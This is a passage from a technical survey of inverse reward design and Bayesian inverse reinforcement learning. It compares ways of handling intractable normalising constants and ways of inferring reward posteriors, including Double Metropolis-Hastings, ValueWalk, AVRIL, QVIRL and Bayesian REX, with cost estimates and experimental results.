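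MaxEnt-Z assumes that the designer could have asked for any trajectory, including those that no available proxy would produce. In the two-route example this makes no difference, and the probability that grass is bad is still 0.88. Now suppose there are ten routes across the lawn, all with the same feature counts, while the designer still has one proxy for the road and one for the lawn. The IRD answer stays at 0.88, but MaxEnt-Z gives 0.97, because the designer now seems to have turned down ten alternatives instead of one. The gap could be much larger in a realistic environment. A robot with four possible moves has about 10^12 action sequences of length 20, and the number of proxies a designer might consider has no particular connection to that figure.

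In a small grid, dynamic programming can sum over all trajectories exactly. In large or continuous environments, the sum is itself intractable, and *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it the main computational challenge of maximum-entropy IRL. The paper's method learns from demonstrations and estimates the sum by drawing trajectories from a background policy. As Chatterjee and Diaconis's result implies, the number of samples needed can again grow exponentially, here with the length and variety of the trajectories.

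The constant also has to be recomputed for every candidate. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) gives this as the reason MCMC over rewards takes so much computation even when the evidence is a set of demonstrations, because each sample requires an inner round of planning. Some IRL methods, including *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by first inferring the long-run value of each action.

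### Short menus and long training runs

The remaining approach, used in Active IRD, is to offer a short menu of proxies. With five proxies, Z(w) is a sum of five terms and needs no approximation. To compare this approach with exact inference over the full set of proxies, Mindermann and colleagues had to cut that set from a million to 10,000.

The menu method assumes that the designer chose from the menu, so it cannot be used to interpret a reward that an engineer has already written. Menus also become unwieldy when the designer sets several weights at once. Mindermann and colleagues allowed nine values when one weight was free, five values per weight when two were free, and three values per weight when three were free, which gives menus of 9, 25 and 27 proxies. With nine values per weight, three free weights would have required a menu of 729 proxies.

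A referee of the IRD paper asked Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to discuss the complexity of their approximations. This complexity matters for deep reinforcement learning. As a rough example, suppose training one agent takes ten hours, Sample-Z uses 1,000 proxies, and the random walk visits 10,000 candidate rewards.

| Approach | Agents to train | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-Z | 1,000 alternatives and the actual proxy | About 10,000 |
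| Sample-Z with each candidate's own term | The same, plus one for every candidate | About 110,000 |
| MaxEnt-Z, solved anew for each candidate | The actual proxy, plus one for every candidate | About 100,000 |
| Menu of five | 5 | 50 |

Ten thousand hours is about 14 months on one machine. A laboratory with 1,000 machines could do it in ten hours, because the sampled proxies do not depend on each other. A random walk is harder to speed up because each proposal depends on where the previous step ended, so 10,000 steps of ten hours take more than 11 years, however many machines are available. Several shorter walks could run in parallel, but each would need time to reach the plausible region. These figures are for one training environment and assume that a single run is enough to show how an agent behaves under a proxy.

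So a well-funded group could afford to run the plain version of Sample-Z. The obstacle is that 1,000 random proxies, or even a million, might not include the right alternatives.

### The same integral for demonstrations

*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) contains the most careful comparison of approximations, though for a closely related problem. It infers rewards from demonstrations and from physical corrections, where a person pushes a robot arm onto a better path. The normalising constant in this problem is an integral over all the trajectories the person could have shown. A program can compute a term of this integral just by simulating a trajectory and adding up its reward, without planning.

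A program can ignore the constant Z when it is the same for every candidate reward. For linear rewards whose weights form a vector of length 1, this depends on whether the feature counts of the possible trajectories are spread the same way in every direction. The paper instead states that Z is constant if and only if the feature counts form a sphere centred at zero. But a solid ball would also do, and a sphere would not if most trajectories were bunched on one side. The paper's practical conclusion still holds, because real features such as distance and height are rarely spread close to evenly in every direction. The feature counts in the two-route example are never negative, so they cannot be centred at zero either.

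A robot that ignores the normalising constants can infer the wrong reward. For example, a robot has to learn whether to hold a cup horizontally, at angle s = 0, or vertically, at s = π/2. The reward is −5(s + 1) if the person wants the cup horizontal and −(π/2 − s) if they want it vertical. The person demonstrates the horizontal position, which earns −5 under the first reward, the best possible score, and about −1.6 under the second, the worst possible score. A robot that compares only these two numbers favours the second reward, because that reward gives higher scores at every angle. At β = 1, it assigns a probability of 0.03 to the correct reward, and raising β makes it more certain of the wrong one. With the exact normalising constants, the correct reward has a probability of 0.95 at β = 1.

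Hoegerman and Losey examine two approximations from earlier robotics work. The sampling approach averages exp(β × reward) over random trajectories, much as Sample-Z does over proxies. The maximum approach replaces the integral with its largest term. In the cup example, the maximum approach gives 0.83 at β = 1 and is within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact answer at β = 5. They prove that the maximum approach's error goes to zero as β grows. A finite sample, however, may miss the best trajectory, which dominates the integral at high β. With ten sampled trajectories, the sampling approach was more accurate at low β and the maximum approach at high β.

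The maximum approach has a counterpart in IRD, in which Z(w) consists only of the candidate's own term. The likelihood then becomes exp(−β × regret), where regret is the designer's proxy's regret in the training environment, as measured by w. This needs no random proxies but requires planning for every candidate.

### Double Metropolis-Hastings

Hoegerman and Losey's own proposal comes from statistics. It builds on the exchange algorithm of Murray and colleagues, which cancels Z without ever estimating it. With a single demonstration ξ, each step of the walk goes as follows:

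1. Propose a candidate w′ near the current w.
2. Simulate a person whose true reward is w′, and let this simulated person produce a trajectory ξ′.
3. Multiply two ratios: the probability of the real ξ under w′ divided by its probability under w, and the probability of the simulated ξ′ under w divided by its probability under w′.
4. Multiply by P(w′) / P(w), and accept or reject w′ as usual.

The first ratio contains Z(w) / Z(w′) and the second contains Z(w′) / Z(w), so the constants cancel. In effect, the algorithm measures how much better w′ explains the real demonstration than w does, and discounts the advantage that w′ has on a trajectory generated for it.

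The exchange algorithm is exact only if ξ′ is a perfect draw from the simulated person's distribution, which is usually impossible or takes too much computation. Double Metropolis-Hastings instead generates ξ′ with an inner random walk over trajectories. Haran and colleagues find the method efficient and fairly easy to set up, but warn that it has no guarantee in practice, because the theory requires the inner and outer walks to grow long together. The user also has to choose the length of the inner walk, and *Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2017) suggests making it proportional to the size of the data, for instance five times that size. For a simulated image of 30 × 30 cells, a diagnostic that Haran and colleagues recommend indicated that at least 100 inner updates were needed.

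Hoegerman and Losey tested the method on a simulated robot arm that pushed a box, closed a door or poured coffee, with two reward features per task. For each task, 100 simulated people gave three demonstrations each. Double Metropolis-Hastings had the lowest average error in the inferred weights on all three tasks, both with noisy people (β = 5) and with consistent ones (β = 25), and ignoring the constant was always worst. For box-pushing with noisy people, its error was significantly lower than that of ignoring the constant (t(99) = 7.8), sampling (t(99) = 3.0) and the maximum (t(99) = 3.7). On the cup example, Double Metropolis-Hastings took 20% longer than sampling or the maximum for the same number of steps. As in the Active IRD experiments, the simulated people followed the same formula that the program used to interpret them.

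Ten people then watched the motion they were supposed to teach and corrected a real robot arm on three tasks with three or four features. Double Metropolis-Hastings again estimated the weights with lower error than each alternative, and the resulting motions had lower regret (p < 0.001 for both). These results come from treating each correction as building on the last, which was more accurate for every method than treating corrections as separate.

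The exchange algorithm requires three simulated trajectories for three separate demonstrations, but Hoegerman and Losey's printed pseudocode mistakenly draws one and counts it three times. The constants still cancel, but the walk no longer targets the correct posterior, even with a perfect inner walk. The method still did well in the simulations, so the error may be small with only three demonstrations, though it would probably grow with more.

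### Simulating a designer

Hoegerman and Losey did not test designed rewards, but the formulas show what this would take. The simulated person becomes a simulated designer, who has the true reward w′ and produces a proxy instead of a trajectory. The inner walk starts at the actual proxy and proposes small changes to it. For each change, the program trains an agent on the altered proxy in the training environment, scores its behaviour with w′, and accepts or rejects the change. The last proxy in the inner walk has some feature counts φ′. With a linear true reward, the outer walk then accepts w′ with probability

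min( 1, P(w′) / P(w) × exp( β · (w′ − w) · (φ̃ − φ′) ) ).

The method avoids computing Z(w), but every inner step includes training an agent. With 10,000 outer steps, 100 inner steps for each, and ten hours of training per agent, the total is ten million hours, or more than 1,100 years on one machine. For demonstrations, the method added only 20% to the running time because each inner step only had to score a trajectory.

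Caching does not make double Metropolis-Hastings worthwhile, because if the inner walk may visit only 1,000 proxies whose behaviour the program already knows, the program can add up the 1,000 terms of Z(w) directly. The method would be worthwhile only if the program could predict the behaviour under a new proxy with little computation. Haran and colleagues describe surrogate models of this general kind, which learn from simulations run in advance and in parallel. For IRD, a surrogate would have to predict feature counts from a proxy's weights, which may be difficult because a tiny change in one weight can switch the vehicle from the road to the lawn.

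A combination that needs less computation would start with the MaxEnt-Z conversion. The program would train one agent on the designer's proxy, treat its behaviour as β demonstrations, and run Double Metropolis-Hastings over trajectories, as Hoegerman and Losey did. This takes ten hours of training and many simulated trajectories. It still assumes that the designer could have asked for any trajectory, and it needs a model that predicts where each altered trajectory leads.

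The inner walk would also have to move far enough from its starting point. If it never moves, φ′ equals φ̃, the exponential equals 1, and the outer walk samples from the prior. An inner walk that is somewhat too short should therefore tend to leave the agent less certain than the evidence warrants. For a cautious planner, this error is safer than the false confidence that comes from sampling too few proxies, but it may make the agent too cautious to do anything useful.

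## Inference without solving the task for every candidate reward

Once a program has turned a designed reward into simulated demonstrations, it can pass them to any IRL method, including several that avoid planning for each candidate reward. These methods come from Bayesian IRL, which infers a posterior over rewards from demonstrations. The usual likelihood treats every action as a separate choice. The probability that a demonstrator takes action a in state s is

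P(a | s) = exp( β · Q(s, a) ) / Σ exp( β · Q(s, b) ),

where the sum runs over the actions b available in s. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking a and then acting optimally, with later rewards discounted. The normalising constant has only a handful of terms here, so it is no longer the obstacle. The Q-values are, because computing them for a candidate reward means solving the whole task. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this can take hours for a single deep Q-network.

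### Sampling values and reading off rewards

Going from Q-values to rewards is much easier than going the other way. The Bellman equation gives

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor below 1. If driving on is worth 8, the best action in the next state is worth 10, and γ is 0.9, then the reward for driving on must be 8 − 9 = −1.

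Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an MCMC method called ValueWalk on this equation. It needs demonstrations, a prior over rewards and, in small tasks, the environment's transition probabilities. Each step of the walk goes as follows:

1. Propose a new set of Q-values.
2. Compute the reward of every state and action with the Bellman equation.
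3. Multiply the prior probability of these rewards by the likelihood of the demonstrations under the Q-values, with a correction for the change of variables.
4. Accept or reject the Q-values and the rewards together.

The method outputs samples of both the rewards and the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues prove that the sampled rewards follow the true posterior in the long run. They assume that the policy implied by the Q-values stays fixed when the Q-values change slightly. This is correct for a policy that always takes the single best action, but only approximately correct for the smoothed policy they use in practice.

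Every part of the calculation is differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient to make long moves that still have a good chance of being accepted. Bajgar and colleagues compared it with PolicyWalk, the original random walk over rewards, and with a version of PolicyWalk that also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The table gives the seconds each method needed per effective sample. The number of effective samples accounts for correlation between neighbouring samples.

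| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, better sampling made inference 13 times faster, and switching to Q-values made it another 24 times faster. On the smallest grid, the two approaches produced matching posteriors.

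In larger tasks, ValueWalk samples the weights of a neural network that outputs Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum, and landing a simulated spacecraft. It reached expert-level scores with fewer demonstrations than Chan and van der Schaar's method, but the networks were small. The lander network has eight inputs, four outputs and two hidden layers of 24 units, or about 900 weights. Sampling still took between 2 and 19 hours on one graphics processor, compared with one to five minutes for Chan and van der Schaar's method. Networks that take Atari screens as input usually have over a million weights, and ValueWalk's random walk becomes impractical over that many.

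### Fitting a posterior and a policy together

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. A program picks a simple family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and adjusts the parameters until the result is as close as possible to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, trains two networks at once on logged demonstrations, with no simulator. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, which together define a normal distribution q. The other outputs Q-values and serves as the policy. For each recorded transition from (s, a) to (s′, a′), the objective adds

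log P(a | s) − KL( q ‖ prior ) + λ · log q( Q(s, a) − γ · Q(s′, a′) ).

The first term favours Q-values that predict the demonstrator's action. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between q and the prior to keep the inferred rewards close to the prior. The third applies the Bellman equation as a soft constraint, favouring Q-values whose implied reward is likely under q. A single training run maximises the sum of the three terms.

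The approximation removes most of the connection between the reward and the evidence. In exact Bayesian inference, each possible reward has its own Q-values, and the likelihood depends on them. AVRIL has one set of Q-values for the whole distribution of rewards. *X-KD* (2026), which adapts the objective to train one language model to imitate another, notes that the likelihood term is not conditioned on the reward and that only the third term links the two.

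Suppose the prior has a variance of 1 and the two networks agree exactly at some transition. The variance that maximises the objective there is 1 − λ if λ is below 1, and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.2, the variance is 0.8 whether the program is given five demonstrations or five thousand. Disagreement between the networks increases the variance, but disagreement is not the same as a lack of evidence.

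AVRIL also treats the rewards of different states as independent, which matters for a cautious planner. Suppose a route crosses 100 cells of lava and the reward of each has a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the total is 10 if the errors are independent, but 100 if all lava has the same unknown value. In a 3 × 3 grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that the true posterior had tight correlations between states and a strong skew that no normal distribution can reproduce.

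AVRIL imitates experts well. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to intensive-care records of doctors' daily decisions about whether to put a patient on a ventilator and, in a harder version, whether to give antibiotics as well. AVRIL predicted the doctors' decisions most accurately of the methods compared in both versions. It also matched the demonstrator's performance on the three control problems. Nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so the medical results cannot show whether the inferred reward is right.

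### Keeping the uncertainty about values

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines the two ideas in a method called QVIRL. Its network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, plus an embedding (a short list of numbers) from which it computes how strongly any two Q-values are correlated. QVIRL then uses the Bellman equation to convert this distribution into one over rewards. The maximum of several normal variables isn't normal, so the method approximates it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

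The paper's best test uses 100 random 8 × 8 grids with five demonstrations of five steps each. These problems are small enough for ValueWalk to provide a near-exact answer. In the table, a return of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the best possible behaviour under the true reward. The cautious planner maximises the average return over the worst tenth of the inferred rewards.

| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Return when planning on the average | Return when planning cautiously |
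|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22.2 | 36.7 |

AVRIL's intervals missed the true reward almost half the time, even though the experimenters had tuned λ on separate grids to favour it. In a smaller grid, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 removed nearly all the uncertainty, and lowering it to 0.1 left the posterior equal to the prior. An agent that used AVRIL's posterior to decide when to be careful would often be confident in the wrong reward.

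QVIRL is the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels. Each input is a stack of four 84 × 84 greyscale frames, or 28,224 numbers. From 20 demonstrations, QVIRL scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single set of Q-values, scored 20.0 and 740. Training QVIRL took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on one graphics processor. The other tasks took between 2 and 15 minutes on a single processor core.

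The Atari scores measure how well the agent plays, and there is no exact posterior to compare with the inferred one, so the results do not show that the reward posterior is accurate. Calibration was good in the grids, where Bayes' rule fixes the balance between prior and evidence, but it may not be in larger tasks, where the experimenters set that balance by hand. The Atari prior also contains a fair amount of engineering. It assumes that similar screens have similar rewards, and it measures similarity with a mixture of image patches, motion, coarse layout and raw pixels whose proportions the experimenters set separately for each game.

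*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) also extends AVRIL, learning one reward network from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, each with its own likelihood. None of these is a designed reward, but the method accepts any evidence whose likelihood a program can compute. On small grids it took about 5 seconds, compared with about 155 for MCMC. It keeps AVRIL's single set of Q-values and presumably has the same trouble with calibration.

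### One pass through a trained network

MCMC and variational inference have to start again whenever new evidence arrives. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher et al., 2025) studies the alternative, amortised inference, in which a network learns in advance to turn any set of observations into an estimate of the posterior. After training, each inference takes one forward pass.

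*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to rewards. The training data cover many tasks, each with recorded trajectories and a separate set of states labelled with their rewards. One network compresses the trajectories into a task embedding, and a second uses the embedding to predict the reward of any state. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions. At deployment, the networks receive trajectories from a new task and return a reward function, without any planning or any model of how people choose their behaviour.

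This allows for evidence that the usual likelihood cannot handle. In one experiment on Meta-World, a simulated robot-arm benchmark, the task was to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations were gestures that merely reached towards the goal. Agents trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, against 90% for agents trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods closed none. In another experiment the arm circled around a wrong position, and the score depended heavily on the amount of training data:

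| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward, for comparison | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The largest data set has 12.8 million reward labels, which came from the simulator. Schwarzer and colleagues note that simpler tasks may need few enough labels for people to collect them by hand.

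The network's main drawback for IRD is that it returns a single reward. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, its predictions converge to the mean of the posterior. If lava is worth +1 in half of the training tasks and −1 in the other half, and the trajectories don't show which value applies, the best prediction is 0. The same averaging made the agent in the two-route example indifferent to lava.

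Amortised methods in cognitive science return a full posterior. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes the usual procedure. A program draws parameters from a prior and simulates data for each draw. One network learns to summarise the data, and another learns to sample from the posterior given the summary. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) is closer to what IRD needs, because its network takes both an environment and the trajectories recorded there as input. However, the network infers cognitive parameters and is trained on exact posteriors, which would be hard to obtain for neural-network rewards.

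### Single rewards and fresh agents

IRL methods that return one reward have long handled larger problems than methods that infer a posterior over rewards. In 2015 Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner replaced the weighted sum in maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network. Their method compares how often the demonstrator visits each state with how often an agent planning on the current reward would, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. It still plans at every training step, but only for one candidate reward. In 2018 Tucker, Gleave and Russell applied adversarial IRL, which learns a reward by distinguishing the agent's behaviour from the expert's, to video games. With an added network that compressed the screens, their method did well on Catcher, a simple game of catching falling objects. On the racing game Enduro it scored points but fell short of the expert. *Q-based Variational Inverse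 Reinforcement Learning* lists later uses of single-reward methods in Google Maps and in self-driving cars in heavy traffic.

All of these use demonstrations as evidence. They show that a neural network can represent a useful reward for large inputs, but they assign lava a single reward value without indicating whether it is a guess.

A method can also imitate well but infer a poor reward. In their control experiments, Bajgar and colleagues took the agent's actions directly from the sampled Q-values, and AVRIL's policy also comes from its Q-network. Their scores therefore don't measure how well a new agent performs after training on the inferred reward, and IRD requires that training as soon as the environment changes. Chan and van der Schaar ran this test on the ventilator data. A new policy trained on AVRIL's reward predicted the doctors' decisions slightly less well than AVRIL's own policy,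 with an area under the curve of 0.904 against 0.917 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Other attempts have gone worse. In *GRACE* (2025), a language model writes reward code to fit demonstrations. Agents trained on this code occasionally failed to learn the right behaviour because the reward was poorly shaped, meaning that it gave too little credit for progress toward the goal. Asking the language model to add such credit made the signal denser. Schwarzer and colleagues saw a more worrying failure. Where their labelled states did not cover the regions that an agent might explore, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the agent could exploit. Exploiting these peaks is reward hacking, and an agent that trains hard is likely to find them.

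An inferred reward that is closer to the true reward does not always lead to a higher return. Baur and colleagues measured the distance between inferred and true rewards in three grids, using a measure that ignores differences that don't affect the best policy. In one grid, the combination of evidence that produced the closest reward (a distance of 0.380) led to a return of 82.3, on a scale where the true reward gives about 100. The combination that produced the most distant reward (0.520) led to a return of 94.1. These are averages over ten runs, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

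### Starting from a designed reward

AVRIL and QVIRL could use a designed reward as evidence through simulated demonstrations, as MaxEnt-Z does for linear rewards. None of the papers on ValueWalk, AVRIL, QVIRL, MAVRL and Supervised Reward Inference reports an experiment that uses a designed reward as evidence.

As with MaxEnt-Z, the conversion discards information about which alternatives the designer really had. It also treats every demonstration as new evidence, even though a simulator can produce any number of them. In the two-route example, one drive along the road at β = 2 makes grass about 7 times more likely to be bad than good. Ten drives raise the ratio to about 485 million, although the designer still made only one choice. The program would therefore have to scale down the likelihood so that all the recorded drives together count as one decision.

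Simulated demonstrations also copy any flaw in the proxy, and other evidence may not correct it. Baur and colleagues tested what happens when the method misjudges how reliable one kind of evidence is. In the two grids used for their main results, the combination of all four kinds kept at least 90% of its performance when the method misjudged comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% when it treated noisy demonstrations as more reliable than they were.

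*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that its posterior is trained only where data are available, and recommends adding trajectories from outside the demonstrations. But if the training environment has no lava, the added trajectories won't contain any either. The network would then extrapolate its mean and variance for lava from grass and dirt, and nothing in the objective makes that variance large.

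MAVRL suggests a better route than simulated demonstrations, because it could use the IRD likelihood itself. Suppose a program has trained agents on the designer's proxy and on N alternatives, and has stored their trajectories. For any sampled reward R, the log-likelihood of the designer's choice is

β · R(chosen) − log Σ exp( β · R(i) ),

where R(i) is the average total reward along agent i's trajectories, and the sum includes the chosen agent. This is the formula for comparisons with more than two options. It is differentiable, needs no Q-values, and requires no planning for new candidate rewards. The designer's real alternatives stay in the calculation, and the evidence counts once. This would make it feasible to infer a neural-network reward from Sample-Z's stored agents, though the sample may still omit the alternatives that matter.

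### A training set of simulated designers

Amortised inference would need a different kind of data, because its network learns from examples of designers whose true rewards are known. Each example would have to contain:

- a training environment;
- a true reward, drawn from a prior over what designers might want;
- the proxy that a simulated designer with this true reward writes for this environment;
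- states labelled with the true reward, including many of a kind that the training environment lacks.

The network would take the environment and the proxy, perhaps as code or as scores on a sample of states, and return a posterior over the reward of any new state. It would have to learn the full posterior, as in the cognitive models, because a posterior mean would not capture the uncertainty about the reward for lava.

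Choosing the proxy is the slowest step. If each designer picks from a menu of five proxies and training an agent on each takes ten hours, then 1,280 environments, the number of tasks Schwarzer and colleagues had, would take 64,000 hours. Adding designers within an environment does not increase the training time, because each new designer only scores trajectories that the program has already stored. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) offers a method that might reduce this time. It trains a network to predict the decision-maker's optimal action and then infers the parameters in the usual way. In a simple problem with a known solution, this recovered the true parameters as well as the exact formula did. For IRD, the corresponding network would predict how an agent behaves under a given proxy.

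The simulated designers would also have to make realistic mistakes. Schwarzer and colleagues' guarantee requires that behaviour at deployment comes from the same distribution as in training. If every simulated designer follows the IRD formula, the network will misread people who judge each state by itself, as most participants Booth and colleagues interviewed did. The formula, with its single β, cannot include such errors directly. A training set could, but someone would first have to collect enough real proxies to know how common each error is.

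The choice of true rewards matters just as much. If the value of lava varies freely among the simulated designers, a well-trained network's estimate of that value will remain uncertain when the proxy omits lava. If nearly all of the designers dislike lava, the network will predict that lava is bad. That could make the robot safer, but the knowledge would come from the people who built the training set, not from the designed reward.

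## Fixing the features and inferring only the last layer

Most of the weights in a reward network turn pixels into features, and only the last layer turns those features into a score. A program can train the network once, freeze every layer except the last, and infer a posterior over the few dozen remaining weights. The reward is again a weighted sum, as in Lavaland, but a network supplies the features. Brown and Niekum (2019) proposed this last-layer posterior for Atari games in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*. A year later, they extended the work with Coleman and Srinivasan in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their method, Bayesian REX (short for "reward extrapolation"), inferred reward posteriors from Atari screens six years before QVIRL did. It uses comparisons between demonstrations as evidence, rather than a designed reward.

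### Turning a screen into 64 features

For each game, Brown and colleagues took 12 mediocre demonstrations from an agent at different stages of training and ranked them by game score. They masked the score on the screen, so the method had only the ranking to go on. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an encoder that compresses four consecutive 84 × 84 greyscale frames into 64 numbers, φ(s).
2. Freeze the encoder and add up φ(s) along each demonstration to get its feature counts, Φ.
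3. Propose a vector w of 64 weights, so that the reward of a state is w · φ(s).
4. Multiply the probabilities that w gives to the 66 comparisons, one for each pair of demonstrations.
5. Accept or reject w by the Metropolis-Hastings rule, and return to step 3.

If demonstration j ranks above demonstration i, the probability in step 4 is

exp( β · w · Φⱼ ) / [ exp( β · w · Φᵢ ) + exp( β · w · Φⱼ ) ].

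The normalising constant has two terms, both computed from recorded trajectories, so the program never has to run a planner. Brown and colleagues set β to 1 and rescale every w to length 1.

A comparison is weaker evidence than an optimal demonstration because it ranks a trajectory against only one other, rather than against everything the demonstrator could have done. In 6 × 6 grids with four features, Bayesian REX lost 1.78 on average, relative to the best policy, with two ranked random trajectories. Standard Bayesian IRL lost 0.04 with two optimal demonstrations. With ten trajectories each, both lost about 0.02.

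The encoder trains on five tasks at once. Four are self-supervised, meaning that the recorded frames and actions supply the right answers:

- predict which action the player took between two consecutive states;
- predict the next encoding from the current one and the action;
- predict how many steps separate two states of the same demonstration;
- reconstruct the frames from the encoding.

In the fifth task, the encoder learns to tell which of two snippets comes from the better demonstration. Every task except reconstruction puts a single layer on top of the encoding, which encourages the encoder to store information in a form that a weighted sum can use.

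The ranking task mattered a great deal. Without it, the best score on Enduro fell from 488 to 0, and on Beam Rider from 5,870 to 180. Ranking alone beat the combination on Breakout and Space Invaders but did worse on the other three games. So the encoder learns much of what it needs from the same comparisons that later determine w. Because the features already fit the ranking before sampling begins, the inference uses this evidence twice, and the posterior is probably somewhat too narrow.

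### A hundred thousand samples in five minutes

Suppose there are m demonstrations of T states each, the random walk makes N proposals, and one pass through the network takes |R| computations. If a proposal could change any weight in the network, the program would have to pass all mT states through it again for every proposal, which takes O(mTN|R|) computations. With a frozen encoder, the total reward of a demonstration is

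Σ w · φ(s) = w · Σ φ(s) = w · Φ,

and Φ does not depend on w. The program passes the mT states through the encoder once and stores m vectors of k numbers. After that, each proposal needs only m dot products of length k. The total falls to O(mT|R| + mkN).

One pass through the Atari encoder takes roughly five million multiplications. For 12 demonstrations of 1,000 states each and 100,000 proposals, the unfrozen network would need about 6 × 10^15 multiplications. The frozen network would need about 6 × 10^10, of which the proposals account for only 8 × 10^7.

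Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. Standard Bayesian IRL needed more than ten hours on a high-end graphics processor to draw one sample, so 100,000 would take over a century. Most of this gap comes from replacing demonstrations with comparisons, which removes the need for planning, and the rest comes from freezing the encoder. The five minutes don't include training the encoder or the 50 million frames of play that each final agent needed.

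### The average reward and the most probable one

Brown and colleagues trained one agent on the average of the sampled rewards and another on the most probable sample. The table shows game scores averaged over 30 runs. T-REX, an earlier method by Brown, Niekum and others, fits one reward to the same ranking.

| Game | Best demonstration | Average reward | Most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
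| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Both agents beat the best demonstration in every game. In Enduro, a racing game, the most probable reward led to less than a third of the average reward's score. (Two tables in the appendix swap these columns, but a separate evaluation of the two Enduro agents, with scores of 497 and 134, agrees with the table here.)

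The average reward was probably the safer choice in Enduro because it keeps mostly what the ranking determined. The comparisons depend only on differences between 12 vectors of feature counts, and these differences span at most 11 of the 64 directions. The ranking therefore gives no evidence about at least 53 directions. Any single sample has arbitrary weights in those directions, while averaging pulls them towards zero.

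### The lower tail as a test for reward hacking

The samples can also help check an agent before anyone deploys it. The program records 100 runs of the agent, averages their feature counts, and multiplies the average by every sampled w. This single matrix multiplication gives one predicted return per sampled reward. If the posterior is right, the true return should exceed the 5th percentile of these returns with 95% probability.

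Brown and colleagues suspected that a policy could be rated highly just for surviving a long time, so they tested one that does nothing. It scores zero in all five games. The next table compares it with policy D, an ordinary, partly trained policy.

| Game | Doing nothing: mean | Doing nothing: 5th percentile | Policy D: mean | Policy D: 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
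| Breakout | 41.2 | 1.0 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Enduro | 245.9 | −31.7 | 526.2 | 192.9 |
| Seaquest | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Space Invaders | 18.8 | 3.8 | 150.5 | 63.8 |

The mean ranks doing nothing above policy D in three games. The 5th percentile corrects this in Beam Rider and Breakout, but not in Seaquest.

In Beam Rider, the idle policy survives for 99,994 frames, until the emulator stops, while policy D lasts about 3,000. The idle policy's mean return is only 0.001 per frame, against 0.019 for policy D, but it accumulates over far more frames. The sampled rewards differ on whether an idle frame is slightly good or slightly bad, and these differences also accumulate, producing the very low 5th percentile. The prior may have made the problem worse, because it rules out any reward that gives the worst demonstration a negative total and so favours rewards that give credit for staying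 alive.

In Breakout, the agent trained on the most probable reward scored 401, but its 5th percentile was −370, far below the 1.0 for a policy that never releases the ball. An operator who trusted the lower bound would have picked the idle policy. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so no demonstration reached the upper layers of bricks, and the ranking could not rule out a reward under which the player should hit only the lower ones. Brown and colleagues then added one run of each policy to the ranking, with the good one at the top and the idle one at the bottom. After they sampled again, the 5th percentile was 289 for the good policy and −13.5 for the idle one.

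For a bell-shaped posterior with mean w̄ and covariance Σ, the 5th percentile of a policy's return is

w̄ · Φ − 1.64 · √( Φᵀ Σ Φ ).

The second term grows when a policy's features extend in directions the evidence doesn't constrain, and it is just as large for a good new strategy as for a disastrous one. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a similar link for language models, showing that penalising a response for how far its features are from those of ordinary responses amounts to pessimism about a linear last layer. A low 5th percentile is therefore best read as a sign of novelty, and a person still has to judge whether the novelty is good or bad.

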